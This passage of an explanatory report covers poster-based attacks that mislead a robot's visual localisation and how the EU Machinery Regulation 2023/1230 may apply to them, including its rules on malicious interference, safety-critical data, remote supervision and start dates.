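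These experiments do not show whether anyone has deliberately misled a working robot, and accident reports may not show it either. After a smooth drift, the software's log contains a normal match count and a position in the middle of the corridor. If someone takes the poster down before investigators arrive, the collision looks like a steering fault. Collisions caused by places that naturally look alike are just as easy to misdiagnose. An operator can preserve the evidence by storing the images behind every accepted loop closure, along with wheel and inertial readings that the software has not corrected with camera data.

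### What the safety rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or used in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Where appropriate to the risks, manufacturers must design control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording could cover a poster hung to mislead a cart, but that is open to interpretation because the clause does not mention cameras or altered scenes.

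A separate requirement on corruption mainly concerns connected devices, software and data. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software. If the cart's safety depends on its map, the map is arguably safety-critical data. But when a poster changes the map, the software is unmodified and running normally, so there is no intervention to record.

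The rules require an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. The machine must also have a remote supervision function that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movement and position, and it must not operate while that function is off. A false position would make that view inaccurate. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space, which a false loop closure could make them do. It is unclear whether a robot that only updates its map counts as self-evolving.

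The regulation excludes means of transport by air, and aeronautical products to the extent that EU aviation law covers the same requirements, so the drone in the Phantom Path scenario would probably fall under aviation rules. It also excludes most household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners.

CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine-tool association, asked to postpone those provisions. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, industry representatives wanted the corruption requirement and a related logging duty to start on 11 December 2027 because the supporting technical standard was late. That delay would not have covered the clause on malicious attempts. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, still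 gave January 2027 as the regulation's start date. It adds that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into a later act, due by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the same amendment also gives 20 January 2027 as the start date.
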